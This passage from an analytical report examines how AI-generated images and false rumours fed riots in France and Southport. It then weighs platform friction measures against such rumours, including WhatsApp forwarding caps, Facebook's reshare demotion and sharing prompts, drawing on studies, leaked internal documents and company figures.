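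These fakes were also unlikely to encourage looting. They naturally provoke anger at migrants and Muslims, so the violence to look for would be reprisals against those groups, perhaps months later and in another country. The German research on Facebook and attacks on refugees gives some reason to worry about such reprisals, but view counts cannot show whether the fakes led to any.

Foreign governments also had an interest in the fakes. A French politician was nearly certain that Russia had interfered, according to Euronews' *Russian intereference "quite certain", says French politician* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron saw no direct foreign involvement in the riots themselves, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Krise in Frankreich* (2026). In the preface to Alliance4Europe's *EU Unrest Report* (2026), the disinformation researcher David Colon similarly writes that the protests were French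 in origin and that no foreign power planned them. He adds, however, that pro-Kremlin and pro-Iranian networks amplified them.

One of those networks, Matryoshka, circulated ten false stories under the names of ten media outlets on 19 October, two days after the worst rioting. According to Colon, its operators send their fakes to fact-checkers and ask them to investigate, because a published refutation brings publicity. A forwarding cap or a filter on private messages would do little to counter this tactic, or to counter the broadcaster CNews, which Zaki names as the main outlet relaying false stories about the protests.

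### Marches that never took place

The AI videos of far-right marches that circulated in Europe in autumn 2026 exaggerated the strength of a movement, rather than inventing a crime as the picture of the elderly couple did. This could matter because, as the study of Rwandan radio suggested, people are more willing to join in violence when they expect others to. A video of a huge march might persuade a sympathiser that the movement is about to win, or an opponent that it is time to fight back.

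In an earlier example, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2026) found that people had used AI content and old, unrelated footage to exaggerate the size of farmers' protests and present them as a rebellion against the European Union. Because the protests were real, a viewer who looked them up would have confirmed that farmers were marching, but not that the crowds were as large as they looked.

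A classifier for incitement would be unlikely to remove such a video, because a peaceful crowd with flags contains no threat and looks the same as a real march. Friction would slow the video's spread, but it would also slow the spread of footage from real marches.

### Southport: a false name did most of the work

The riots that followed the Southport murders show that a rumour can be dangerous with little or no AI. On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England. Within hours, posts on X gave the attacker an invented name, "Ali Al-Shakati", and said he was an asylum seeker who had arrived by boat. Channel3 Now, a website that looked like a news outlet, repeated the name. Merseyside Police said it was wrong, but on the evening of 30 July a crowd attacked officers outside the town's mosque. Riots spread to other towns and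 cities over the following week.

The Guardian reported that an X account called Europe Invasion posted an AI image less than three hours after the murders. It showed bearded men in Muslim dress outside Parliament, one of them waving a knife, behind a crying child in a Union Jack T-shirt. It had about 900,000 views within days. The disinformation researcher Marc Owen Jones counted at least 27 million impressions in roughly a day for posts saying or speculating that the attacker was a Muslim, a migrant or a foreigner. The gap is wide, though it compares one picture with a whole category of posts. The picture also did not identify the killer, so its meaning depended on the rumour.

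Publishing the attacker's real name did not end the riots either. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to identify him as Axel Rudakubana, who was born in Cardiff. Three days later a crowd attacked a hotel near Rotherham that housed asylum seekers and tried to set it on fire. By then the rioters' anger no longer depended on the false name, and perhaps it never had.

British inquiries have since emphasised factors other than AI. In April 2025 the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee concluded that the lack of official information after the murders had left a vacuum in which misinformation grew. In May the police inspectorate found no compelling evidence that any group had planned and coordinated the disorder, and said that most offenders lived locally. In July the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticised platforms whose algorithms and advertising reward engaging content,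 whether or not it is true.

A perfect detector of AI images would not have flagged the name "Ali Al-Shakati". An incitement classifier would also have struggled with it, because a name and an immigration status are not a call for violence. Slowing every reshare in the first day might have helped the police correction catch up, but the attack in Rotherham suggests that this would have prevented only part of the violence.

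### What AI adds to a rumour

AI's clearest addition is apparent proof of things that nobody filmed. Someone who wants to pass off old footage as new must find a clip that fits. In the French examples, a sports shop in Los Angeles could pass for one in Paris because shops look alike, but no archive contains a video of migrants covering the Eiffel Tower in flags, so somebody had to generate it.

AI also makes it easy to adapt an image to a particular place, though it can get local details wrong. The elderly couple stood near a bollard unlike those in Paris, and an AI picture of the city on fire left out the Seine. Fact-checkers are more likely to benefit from such mistakes than frightened people looking at their phones.

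The speed of generation matters less than it might seem. The image of the couple appeared on the day of the riots, but an old clip with a new caption could have appeared just as quickly, and the false name in Southport only had to be typed. Speed matters most when a rumour is specific and no suitable footage exists.

The volume of AI-generated material is growing. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) found that 252 of 1,605 articles published by European fact-checkers, a record 16%, were about AI-made or AI-altered content. The figure depends on what fact-checkers chose to investigate and does not measure what people saw, but it suggests that most of the falsehoods they dealt with still involved no AI. Much cheaper generation could change this.

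The road-widening scheme in Ujjain, the price of fuel in France and the murder of three children in Southport were real grievances that AI did not create. Trusted senders mattered a great deal in the kidnapping rumours, and a convincing picture does not automatically come with one. In France, officials, a police union and a television channel gave credibility to material they had not made. The most practical message in Ujjain gave a time and a place.

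Nobody has yet studied these fakes the way researchers studied Rwandan radio or German Facebook pages. Based on police statements, fact-checks and view counts, AI may have made some of this violence worse, but nobody has proved that it caused the violence.

### When real footage is called fake

AI can also affect unrest when people wrongly believe it was used. On 21 October Macron told reporters in Qatar that there had been "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". According to ABC News' *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), he did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were false. He was responding partly to US President Donald Trump, who had blamed Muslim migrants for the riots without evidence.

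Macron was right that such images existed. Full Fact had published its check of the Eiffel Tower picture two days earlier, so he could have named an example. But a president benefits if people doubt footage of disorder in his country, just as Trump benefited from footage that seemed to support his views on immigration.

Popular AI (2026), in *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, connects the remark to the "liar's dividend", a term the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced. As convincing fakes become common, people can more easily deny genuine recordings. Suppose a witness films police beating a protester. The police can say that the clip looks generated, without producing a video of their own, and the witness must then prove that it is real before anyone discusses the beating. By the time an expert has examined the file, public attention may have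 moved on.

A vague accusation makes this worse because viewers can apply it to anything they don't want to believe. Popular AI includes a post about events in Marseille on 17 October with 47.8 million views, several times as many as the best-known fakes. Neither the article nor anything Macron said establishes whether the footage is authentic. A supporter of the government could dismiss the clip as one of the AI images, while an opponent could take it as proof that Macron was lying.

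Common sense is a poor way to settle such disputes. The Pink Panther at a riot was fake, as a viewer might reasonably have guessed, but 李 notes that real protesters dressed up as Captain America and Superman.

Popular AI argues that officials who call footage fake should name the clip, explain how others can check it and correct themselves if they are wrong. That seems a reasonable minimum, though the article does not measure how many people Macron's remark misled. If people distrust all video while violence is spreading, a fabricated video of an atrocity may anger fewer of them, but genuine footage of an attack may also not bring help, and a recording that disproves a rumour may not calm anyone.

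## Forwarding caps on WhatsApp

A forwarding cap applies equally to real and fabricated footage, because nobody has to judge whether the footage is real. WhatsApp introduced its first cap in July 2018, while the lynchings in India were continuing, and has tightened the rules several times since. The company's figures indicate that people forward less as a result, and simulations suggest that a cap delays even very contagious messages. No study appears to have tested whether the caps prevented any violence.

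### From 256 chats to one

Before the first cap, users could forward a message to up to 256 people at once, and recipients saw no sign that it was a forward, according to MIT Technology Review. WhatsApp announced a test of lower limits on 19 July 2018 in *More changes to forwarding* (2018). Fortune (2018) reports that the Indian government warned the same day that it might sue the company over false rumours. India got the strictest version of the test, and WhatsApp also removed the quick-forward button beside photos and videos there, explaining that Indians forwarded more than people in any other country.

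| From | How far a user could forward a message at one time |
|---|---|
| Before July 2018 | About 250 chats |
| July 2018 | 20 chats, but 5 in India |
| January 2019 | 5 chats everywhere |
| April 2020 | 1 chat, if the message had already gone through at least five forwards |
| May 2022 | No more than 1 group, if anyone had forwarded the message before |

Chris Daniels, then the vice-president responsible for WhatsApp, wrote in *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* that some politicians in the country's 2018 election campaign had promised to fight to raise the worldwide forwarding limit from 20 chats to 200, while other people wanted it lowered. He acknowledged that both good and bad information could still go viral under the limit of 20. Three months later, the company extended India's limit of five to everyone.

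The one-chat limit came early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when users told WhatsApp that the amount of forwarding felt overwhelming. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is enabling new forwarding limits* describes how the less well-known 2022 rule arrived in test versions of the app that spring. The rule applies particularly to groups, where one forward can reach hundreds of people.

WhatsApp confirmed all these limits in 2024 in answers to the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that was campaigning for stronger measures during elections. Mozilla's *WhatsApp responds to our elections questions* reproduces the answers, which appear to be the latest full public statement of the rules. The announcement of the five-chat limit was still on WhatsApp's blog, unchanged, in 2026, so the rules were probably still in force. The company also applies the limit of five to posts from Channels, its feature for broadcasting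 to large audiences.

### How the app counts forwards

WhatsApp can limit forwarding even though its servers cannot read encrypted messages. WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* explains that each message carries a hidden counter that goes up by one when someone forwards it. The counter does not record who wrote or forwarded the message. Once the count reaches five, the app shows a double arrow and lets the user forward the message to only one chat at a time.

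The counter measures how long a chain of forwards is, not how many people have received the message. *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp* (Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues, 2025) describes the "forwarded many times" label as a sign that a message has passed through at least five separate users after its original sender. Each copy has its own count. If one person forwards a video to 300 groups, five at a time, it arrives in each group with a count of one, even though it may have reached thousands of people.

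The rules therefore take effect at different points in a cascade. Suppose one member of each group forwards a message once to as many new groups as the rules allow. The number of new groups at each step would be as follows.

| Forward | Cap of 20 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 5 plus the 2020 rule | Cap of 5 plus the 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 400 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
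| Third | 8,000 | 125 | 125 | 5 |
| Fifth | 3.2 million | 3,125 | 3,125 | 5 |
| Sixth | 64 million | 15,625 | 3,125 | 5 |

Real cascades don't grow this neatly, because groups share members and few people use their full allowance. But the table shows that a message could have passed through nearly 4,000 groups by the time the one-chat limit of 2020 applies. The 2022 rule applies from the second forward.

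The last column is also too optimistic, because several members of a group may forward the same message. With a cap of one chat, the simple formula for the reproduction number, *R*, reduces to the number of new readers in that chat multiplied by the share of them who forward the message. The median group in the Uttar Pradesh data had 104 members. If each forward reaches a group of that size, and nobody there has seen the message before, *R* is above 1 whenever more than about 1% of readers forward it. The share could easily be higher than that for a kidnapping warning that asks parents to share it.

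Group size matters as much as the cap, and WhatsApp has raised it from 256 members to 1,024. Forwarding a message to five full groups in 2019 reached 1,280 people, and forwarding it to one full group now reaches almost as many. WhatsApp has also added communities, which make it easier to message several groups at once. *Misinformation Campaigns through WhatsApp and Telegram in Presidential Elections in Brazil*, an article in Communications of the ACM, argues that such additions leave some of the earlier restrictions in place "just for the sake of appearances". That is a little harsh, since few groups are anywhere near full. Daniels wrote in 2018 that most groups in Brazil had about six members. But a rumour can still reach the most people per forward in the largest groups.

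### The company's figures

WhatsApp told Mozilla that the five-chat limit reduced forwarding by over 25%, and that the one-chat limit reduced the number of much-forwarded messages by over 70%. These are the only figures for the whole service, which outside researchers cannot observe. The second reduction is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, but neither figure comes with the underlying data or a comparison group.

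The starting date for the 25% figure is unclear. India already had a limit of five when WhatsApp extended it to the rest of the world in January 2019. If WhatsApp compared forwarding just before and just after that date, the fall came from other countries and isn't evidence about India, where the lynchings happened. If the comparison began in July 2018, it includes India, but forwarding may also have fallen because that summer's panic ended.

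The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020) reported the 70% figure on 27 April, less than three weeks after WhatsApp announced the one-chat limit. WhatsApp said forwarding had risen sharply at the start of the pandemic, so some of the fall might have happened without the limit. When the company repeated the figure four years later, it did not say whether the effect had lasted.

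The number of forwards also doesn't measure the number of readers, since a forward to one person and a forward to a group of 200 each count as one. If users responded to the cap by forwarding less to small chats but just as much to large groups, exposure would have fallen by much less than 25%. The count of much-forwarded messages also misses some, because sending a saved copy as a new message resets the counter. Melo, Hoseini and colleagues (2024) found in *Don’t Break the Chain* that 59% of the duplicates of flagged content in Brazilian political groups had no flag.

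Neither figure separates harmful messages from harmless ones. If every message lost a quarter of its forwards at each step, one with an *R* of 1.2 would drop to 0.9 and die out, but one with an *R* of 1.5 would drop to about 1.1 and keep growing. The cap would then stop many moderately popular messages but only slow the most alarming ones. Mozilla complained that it could not judge WhatsApp's claim of success without knowing how the company measured it against disinformation campaigns and other harmful content.

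### Simulating a limit of 5, 20 or 256

The best-known independent test is a simulation in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (Melo, Vieira and colleagues, 2019). The researchers first joined public groups for political discussion through invitation links and recorded what people posted from 60 days before a national election to 15 days after it.

| Country | Groups | Users | Different images |
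|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5,839 | 362,739 | 509,000 |
| Brazil | 414 | 17,465 | 258,000 |
| Indonesia | 217 | 8,388 | 16,000 |

The researchers followed images because people usually pass them on unaltered. They gave each image a digital fingerprint so that software could recognise near-identical copies in different groups. About 80% of the images appeared only once. Among those that reached at least two groups, 80% disappeared within two days, but a few were still circulating after two months.

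The researchers then linked any two groups that had a member in common. In the Indian network, 93% of the groups belonged to a single connected cluster, and any two groups were about three links apart on average. Fabrício Benevenuto, one of the researchers, told Poynter (2019) that the team had not expected the groups to be so connected.

The simulation treats a message as an infection. Every user starts as susceptible, meaning that the message has not reached them. A user becomes exposed when it arrives in one of their groups, and infected when they forward it. The model is called Susceptible-Exposed-Infected, or SEI, after these stages. It has three parameters:

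- α, or virality, is the probability that a user who has seen the message shares it.
- β, which the paper calls exposition, is the rate at which exposed users become infected. The paper's definitions of α and β overlap, and the researchers set both to 0.1 in several runs.
- φ, the forward limit, is the largest number of groups to which an infected user can send the message.

Each run starts with one infected user, chosen at random, who forwards the message to at most φ groups. Every member of those groups becomes exposed, and some of them forward the message in the same way. Melo and colleagues compared φ = 5 (the rule in 2019), φ = 20 (the previous rule) and φ = 256 (the limit for broadcast lists).

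Lower limits slowed the message but did not stop it. With any of the three limits, it could spread through the whole network within about 60 rounds. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the delay. One passage in the results describes the limits as slightly reducing the speed of spread, while another gives a reduction of about tenfold, whatever the virality. The conclusion mentions a delay of up to a hundredfold for a limit of five compared with the original 256. That may be the most extreme case, but the paper does not explain the difference. Tenfold is the safer figure to quote, though it is still a result from a model.

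The finding that caps cannot stop a message is also partly a result of the model's design. In the basic version, users who have seen a message never lose interest in it and keep having chances to forward it. In a connected network, the message therefore tends to reach everyone eventually, and a cap can only change how long this takes.

Melo and colleagues partly addressed this by giving messages a limited lifetime. With a cap of five and both probabilities at 0.1, a message that lasted 100 rounds reached more than half of the users in all three countries, and one that lasted 150 rounds reached nearly everyone. These runs are more realistic, but they used only the cap of five, so they cannot show how many messages would stop spreading under that cap but continue under a cap of 20. A forwarding probability of 0.1 is also very high for an ordinary message, though perhaps not for a warning about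 stolen children.

### Hours of delay against minutes of violence

The researchers converted rounds into minutes by making simulated users wait before forwarding, using delays from the real data. With a cap of five, the fastest Indian version exposed 60% of users within 200 minutes. In Brazil a message took about two days to infect half of the users, and in Indonesia it took more than two weeks to infect over 80%.

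The Indian result probably overstates how fast a rumour travels between ordinary people. Over half of the repeat posts in India came within ten minutes of the previous one, compared with a fifth in the other two countries, and the researchers traced this to automated, spam-like posting. Public political groups are also better connected than the family and village groups that carried the kidnapping rumours. But India already had its five-chat limit when the researchers collected these posts in 2019, so the 200-minute figure already includes any slowing from the cap.

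A delay is useful only if the rumour needs time to spread. If a rumour would cross a district in a day through forwarding alone, a tenfold delay gives the police and village leaders ten days. A delay could have helped in the week before the Rainpada killings, but not during the half hour in Murki, when there was no chain of forwards for a cap to slow.

Somebody also has to use the extra time to correct the rumour. Garimella and colleagues collected 1,391 frequently forwarded messages from private groups in India, Indonesia and Colombia, and found only a handful of cases in which a member challenged a false claim. Most groups are therefore unlikely to correct a rumour themselves, so the correction would have to come from the police, a fact-checker or a local leader.

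### Harmful messages still travel further

The Uttar Pradesh messages that Liu and colleagues analysed came from 5,953 groups between October 2023 and June 2024, after all the caps were in place. The table extends the earlier comparison of hateful and harmless items to the other types of message, again using breadth (*b*, further groups per group) and depth (*h*, layers) to calculate the size of a full tree.

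| Type of message | Breadth *b* | Depth *h* | Groups in a full tree | Compared with unlabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 3.82 | 4.92 | About 990 | 5.8 times |
| Hate speech | 3.78 | 4.89 | About 910 | 5.3 times |
| Misinformation | 3.68 | 4.86 | About 770 | 4.5 times |
| Harmless but much forwarded | 3.47 | 4.77 | About 530 | 3.1 times |
| Unlabelled | 2.85 | 4.50 | About 170 | 1 |

These totals fit the researchers' estimate that harmful messages reach about five times as many people as normal ones, and nearly twice as many as harmless messages that people had also forwarded many times. The second comparison is fairer because every harmful item in the table carried the "forwarded many times" mark, while most of the unlabelled messages did not.

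The tree sizes depend heavily on the assumption that the researchers saw 2% of the groups a message reached. If the true share was 1%, a hateful item would have reached about 1,860 groups, and if it was 5%, only about 360. In both cases, hateful messages would still have reached more than five times as many groups as unlabelled ones.

The estimates show that harmful messages can still spread widely under the caps, but they do not measure the caps' effect, because there is no matching sample from before 2018. On average, a group passed a hateful item to nearly four other groups, even though a user could forward a much-forwarded message to only one chat at a time. The most likely explanation is that several members forwarded it, or that some members forwarded it repeatedly.

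By the same arithmetic, modest friction could still be worthwhile. If a tighter rule reduced the breadth of hateful items by a tenth, from 3.78 to 3.40, and left their depth unchanged, the full tree would shrink from about 910 groups to 560, a fall of 38%. For unlabelled messages, the same cut would shrink the tree by about 34%. Friction therefore shrinks the widest cascades slightly more, without anyone having to identify them as harmful.

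### Paying people to see less

Experiments can test what happens when people see less on WhatsApp, although none has randomly assigned the caps themselves. For *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 700 users in Brazil before the 2022 presidential election. A randomly chosen group turned off automatic downloads of photos, videos and audio for three weeks and agreed not to open such files manually. The researchers offered money for this and monitored whether people complied, according to Ventura and Tucker's slides, *Deactivation Experiments* (2025).

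After the vote, participants looked at eight news headlines, four true and four false, and said which they had seen before and which they believed. The treatment reduced their recall of the false stories by 0.38 standard deviations, and of the true ones by considerably less. Participants became no better on average at telling true stories from false ones, and their political polarisation and well-being did not change.

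The average combines two opposite effects. People who had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at recognising false rumours, while those who rarely received it became worse. The first group is closer to the people a cap is meant to protect. But the study was small, and Ventura and Tucker describe its statistical power as low.

A larger successor, *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, covered Brazil, India and South Africa in 2024. Its final sample had 2,220 people, 653 of them in India. For the four weeks before their country's election, some participants avoided photos, videos and audio, and others kept to a short daily time limit (ten minutes according to the paper's abstract, five according to the slides). Both treatments reduced exposure to misinformation and uncivil political discussion, but people also kept up less well with political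 news. Political attitudes again stayed the same. This time well-being improved, especially among people who spent more time offline.

The case for friction is that a small obstacle reduces exposure and that people who see less will think differently. These results support the first claim but are less encouraging about the second. Three differences also limit what the results imply for violence.

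- The researchers changed what individuals saw, while their friends and relatives carried on as before and could still tell them the rumours. A cap changes what a whole village receives.
- Voters usually have settled views about the candidates long before the last month of a campaign. A parent may never have thought about kidnappers until the first video arrives, so that exposure could matter more.
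- The obstacle affected opening a file, whereas a cap affects passing it on.

### No direct evidence on violence

Neither WhatsApp nor any independent researcher appears to have published a study of whether the caps reduced attacks. The timing of the first limit does not show whether they did, because the 2018 panic may have been ending anyway.

The January 2019 limit made a better comparison possible. It applied only to people with the latest version of the app, and DW's *WhatsApp restricts message forwarding* (2019) reported that Android phones would get it before iPhones. WhatsApp could have compared the spread of much-forwarded messages in places where many people had updated the app with places where few had, and researchers could then have looked for a difference in violence. But people who update promptly differ from those who don't, messages cross district boundaries, and fatal attacks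 are rare enough that a real effect might not have shown up.

The caps almost certainly reduced forwarding and probably slowed the spread of rumours. It is plausible that the slower spread led to fewer attacks in places where fear had been building for days or weeks, but this is an inference, because the evidence does not cover attacks.

### What a cap does to everything else

The much-forwarded items the fact-checker reviewed in Uttar Pradesh included 1,149 normal messages and 628 harmful ones. The one-chat limit therefore slowed almost two normal messages for every harmful one, and about ten for every item of hate speech. The normal messages were mainly advertising, entertainment, greetings, useful or inspirational messages, news and religious material. The balance varies between countries. Garimella and colleagues found misinformation in over a quarter of the Indian messages they collected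 and 30% of the Indonesian ones, but only 10% of the Colombian ones.

Delaying a "good morning" card does little harm, and few messages carry the "forwarded many times" mark. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024), which describes the tool that Liu and colleagues' donors used, reports that such messages make up roughly 1% of the total in both India and Brazil. The 2022 rule affects far more messages, because it lets users send any forwarded message on to only one group at a time. About 24% of the donated Uttar Pradesh messages that had a forwarding count had been forwarded at least once.

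The cap's serious drawback is that it slows urgent messages that have to travel far. A warning about a flooded road mostly matters to people nearby, who can get it in one or two forwards. But an appeal for a rare blood type may have to pass through many strangers before it reaches a donor, and the cap slows it just as it leaves the circle of people who know the patient. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. When WhatsApp imposed the one-chat limit in April 2020, it acknowledged that people were forwarding helpful information and organising support for health workers.

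Official information does not have to spread through forwards. During the pandemic, the World Health Organization and more than 20 national health ministries used WhatsApp to send hundreds of millions of messages directly to people who had asked for them. A state police force could send corrections the same way. Residents who want to warn the next village about a real mob have no such channel, but they can still write a new message or make a phone call.

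A temporary cap would limit these drawbacks to the days when the danger is greatest. Mozilla asked WhatsApp to add a "pause and reflect" step before forwarding during elections. WhatsApp refused, arguing that extra friction would slow an even larger number of harmless messages, that people disagree about when an election period begins, and that a limit in one country would miss its citizens abroad. The first objection is valid. The other two are weaker when the cap is a response to a riot or a kidnapping panic, which usually has a known location, and most of the people who might join a crowd are already there. WhatsApp can also set a different limit for one country, as it did in July 2018 when it capped forwards at five in India and 20 everywhere else.

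## Slowing reshares on public feeds

WhatsApp can slow a message only by limiting what its users send. Facebook can also let people share a post freely but rank it lower in their friends' feeds, so that fewer of them see it. It can read the posts too, which makes the effects of friction easier to measure than on an encrypted app. Facebook's staff planned tests of such measures in countries at risk of violence, and academics have studied related ones in the United States. Several reduced what people saw, but nobody appears to have measured whether they reduced violence.

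### How the feed came to reward resharing

In December 2017 Facebook began rebuilding its feed around "meaningful social interactions", a score based on how people respond to one another's posts. According to Amnesty International's *A Death Sentence for My Father* (2023), which examines the company's role in the war in northern Ethiopia, the aim was to show people more from friends and family and less from publishers. But when a friend reshared a post from a Page (a public profile for a publisher, business or politician), the score treated it the same as the friend's own posts. One employee wrote that a post's ability to attract reshares had come to dominate the ranking of material from Pages.

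A publisher could reach a large audience by provoking people into resharing. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported a warning from Facebook researchers that "misinformation, toxicity, and violent content are inordinately prevalent among reshares".

The problem grew with distance from the original post. A reshare of that post has a depth of one, a reshare of the reshare has a depth of two, and so on. Social Media Today describes internal research in which people were four times as likely to see misinformation in a share of a share as in a typical photo or link, and 20 times as likely in India. A post reaches a high depth only if several people in a row pass it on, so the posts that do tend to be the ones that provoke people most.

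### The leaked plan for countries at risk

A Facebook team that worked on societal violence proposed to use this pattern. Its plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, was to compare three changes to ranking, which the team called levers, for use in a crisis. The plan is one of more than 1,300 internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed. Gizmodo later published many of them, and Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues list them by topic in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*.

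- A reshare speed limit would slow any post that was moving quickly down a chain of reshares.
- Depth demotion would show reshares with a depth of two or more to fewer people. A friend's reshare of an original post would keep its normal reach.
- The last lever would remove a model that raised a post's rank if people seemed likely to reshare it. Users could still reshare the post, but Facebook would no longer promote it for that reason.

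Facebook had already removed the model for posts that its software classified as related to civic matters or health. The team wanted to remove it for all posts, because the civic classifier missed too much in many of the countries at risk. The measure would then have slowed reshares without depending on classification.

The experiment was to last a month and cover most of the countries Facebook considered most at risk, excluding the United States. It would include 4% of users, with 3% divided among the three levers and 1% in a control group with the usual feed. Staff would then compare how much inflammatory content, misinformation and "essential content" people saw, and how much they used Facebook.

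The team gave two reasons for using measures that ignored the content of posts. These measures could fill gaps where Facebook lacked fact-checkers or working classifiers, and they were easier to defend than judgements about individual posts. The team also wrote that the measures had achieved "the highest recall against content that could potentially lead to violence" in crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

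The note gives no results for the experiment and no figures for the claim about recall. In the comments, one colleague pointed out that the data linking depth to harmful content came only from the United States. Another replied that Facebook had already used depth demotion in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia and found it effective against inflammatory content. The same colleague added that the experiment would provide more robust data.

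The claim is still plausible, partly because detection was so weak. Platformer's *The tier list* reports that Facebook had no misinformation classifiers for Ethiopia, Myanmar or Pakistan, although it had put all three in its highest risk category. Even across the whole platform, the company deleted about 0.6% of violence and incitement, according to internal estimates discussed in Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*. Slowing every deep reshare in every language could easily affect a larger share of harmful posts. But it would only reduce the number of people who see a post, whereas a post caught by a classifier might be removed altogether.

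Good results from the test would also have understated what depth demotion could do across a whole country. Suppose it halves the audience of every reshare at a depth of two or more. A user in a 1% test sees about half as many deep reshares, while nearly everyone else keeps seeing and resharing posts as before. If Facebook demoted deep reshares for everyone, half as many people would see a post at depth two, so about half as many would reshare it. Demotion would then halve the audience again at each further step, leaving about a quarter of the usual audience at depth three and an eighth at depth four.

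Slower resharing might also not have helped in a case from Ethiopia. In December 2020 several Facebook pages accused Itsay Assefa, a Tigrayan businessman in the Oromia region, of supporting an armed group. One post also named eight other people and urged readers to share it so that it would reach the intelligence service and the police. In late 2022 militiamen killed Itsay and a son at home. His daughter, who was not there, told Amnesty International that relatives had heard the killers repeat the accusations from Facebook. Some of the posts were still up in May 2023. As with the Telegram posts in Myanmar, a smaller audience might still have included the killers, so removing the posts at any time in those two years would have been a better defence.

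### What Facebook's own figures show

A Facebook data scientist's report of April 2019 estimated that controls on deep reshares would reduce political misinformation in links by 25% and halve the number of photos containing it, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook ahead of the Jan. 6 insurrection*. The report's example was a doctored video of the politician Nancy Pelosi that made her speech sound slurred. Nearly half of the video's views came from deep reshares.

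Social Media Today quotes figures from a leaked study that make these estimates easier to judge.

| Type of content | Share of views at a depth of two or more |
|---|---|
| Photos containing misinformation | 65% |
| Links containing misinformation | 38% |
| Posts from Pages | About 20% |

If Facebook stopped showing deep reshares, it would remove at most 65% of the views of false photos and 38% of the views of false links. The estimated reductions of a half and a quarter are therefore ambitious but possible, though they cover only political misinformation. A ban on deep reshares would also reduce views of false content more than views of Pages, without anyone having to judge individual posts. The table shows that Pages would lose about a fifth of their views, while the share lost would be about twice as large for false links and three times as large for false photos.

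Slowing deep reshares would still slow a great deal of harmless material. For example, if a hypothetical 0.5% of ordinary posts in an Indian feed were misinformation and deep reshares were 20 times as likely to be, 90% of deep reshares would not be misinformation. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone made this objection in 2021, calling the measure "so blunt" that the company used it sparingly. A former employee told NPR that Facebook had resisted making it permanent.

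The bluntness of slowing all reshares is easier to accept in a crisis because finding and removing individual posts is often slow. Goldstein (2023) found that Facebook posts normally received 90% of their engagement within 30 hours. Facebook removed posts after a median of 21 hours, which prevented only 21.2% of their expected engagement. Slowing reshares could make the same removals more effective, because fewer people would have seen a post by the time a moderator removed it.

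### Removing reshares for three months

Academics working with Meta, Facebook's parent company, tested a more drastic measure around the US election of 2020. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Reshares on Social Media Amplify Political News*, randomly assigned consenting American users to a feed with no reshares at all for three months. This was a large change, since reshares made up about a quarter of the posts in people's feeds, according to R Street Institute's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*

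People whose feeds had no reshares saw substantially less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources. They clicked and reacted less, and visited fewer partisan news stories. They also knew less about the news, although the researchers were unsure how far that result would apply to Facebook users in general. Political polarisation and other political attitudes did not detectably change.

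The loss of knowledge would be harmful in an emergency, because a feed that hides a reshared rumour may also hide a reshared police denial.

The lack of change in attitudes is evidence that reshares don't quickly change many people's political opinions. It is much weaker evidence about incitement, because an average can stay almost the same while a few people change a great deal. For example, in a town with 20,000 Facebook users, a month of reshared rumours might make 30 of them willing to join a mob, which is enough people to kill someone, and have no effect on the rest. If each of the 30 moves 50 points on a 100-point scale of hostility, the town's average rises by 0.075 points, which an ordinary survey would not detect.

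Like the WhatsApp experiments, this experiment changed what scattered individuals saw, not what a whole town saw. A post showing where a crowd is meeting can also lead someone to join an attack without first making them more polarised.

A newer paper from the same research project strengthens the finding about ordinary opinion. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the treatment cut exposure to sources that repeatedly published misinformation by about 70% on both platforms. It had no measurable effect on many outcomes the researchers had specified in advance, even among participants who had previously seen a lot of such material.

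That last group matters because exposure was highly concentrated, and the average user had little exposure to remove. But people who read many unreliable websites are not necessarily close to committing violence. The experiment shows that a platform can remove most of this exposure, but that doing so is unlikely to change people's beliefs within a few months.

### Asking people to stop and think

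A platform can also interrupt people who are about to share, without changing the feed. NJIT's *Most Facebook News Links Are Unread by Users Sharing Them, Study Finds* gives one reason to try this. In an analysis of more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020, about 75% of shares of news links came from people who had not clicked the link.

Twitter, now X, began asking users in 2020 whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it. The company reported that people who saw the prompt opened articles 40% more often, but it did not say how much less they shared. Around the US election it tried a stronger version, which invited everyone who pressed the retweet button to add a comment first. Retweets and quote tweets together fell by 20%. Many of the added comments were one word long, so the extra step seems to have reduced sharing without making people say much more.

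Other prompts appear only on suspect material. In 2021 TikTok put a warning on videos whose claims its fact-checkers could not verify, and asked viewers who tried to share one whether they were sure. In TikTok's test, viewers shared these videos 24% less. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2022) tested a prompt that Twitter showed when software flagged a reply as likely to be offensive, in *Reconsidering Tweets*. Users in the prompted group posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than those in the control group.

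Pennycook and Rand (2022) combined 20 of their own survey experiments, with 26,863 participants, in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*. Getting people to think about accuracy reduced their intention to share false headlines by 10%.

| Prompt | Who saw it | Effect | Type of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: read the article first | People retweeting an article they had not opened | 40% more article openings | Friction |
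| Twitter: add a comment | Everyone who pressed retweet | 20% less sharing | Friction |
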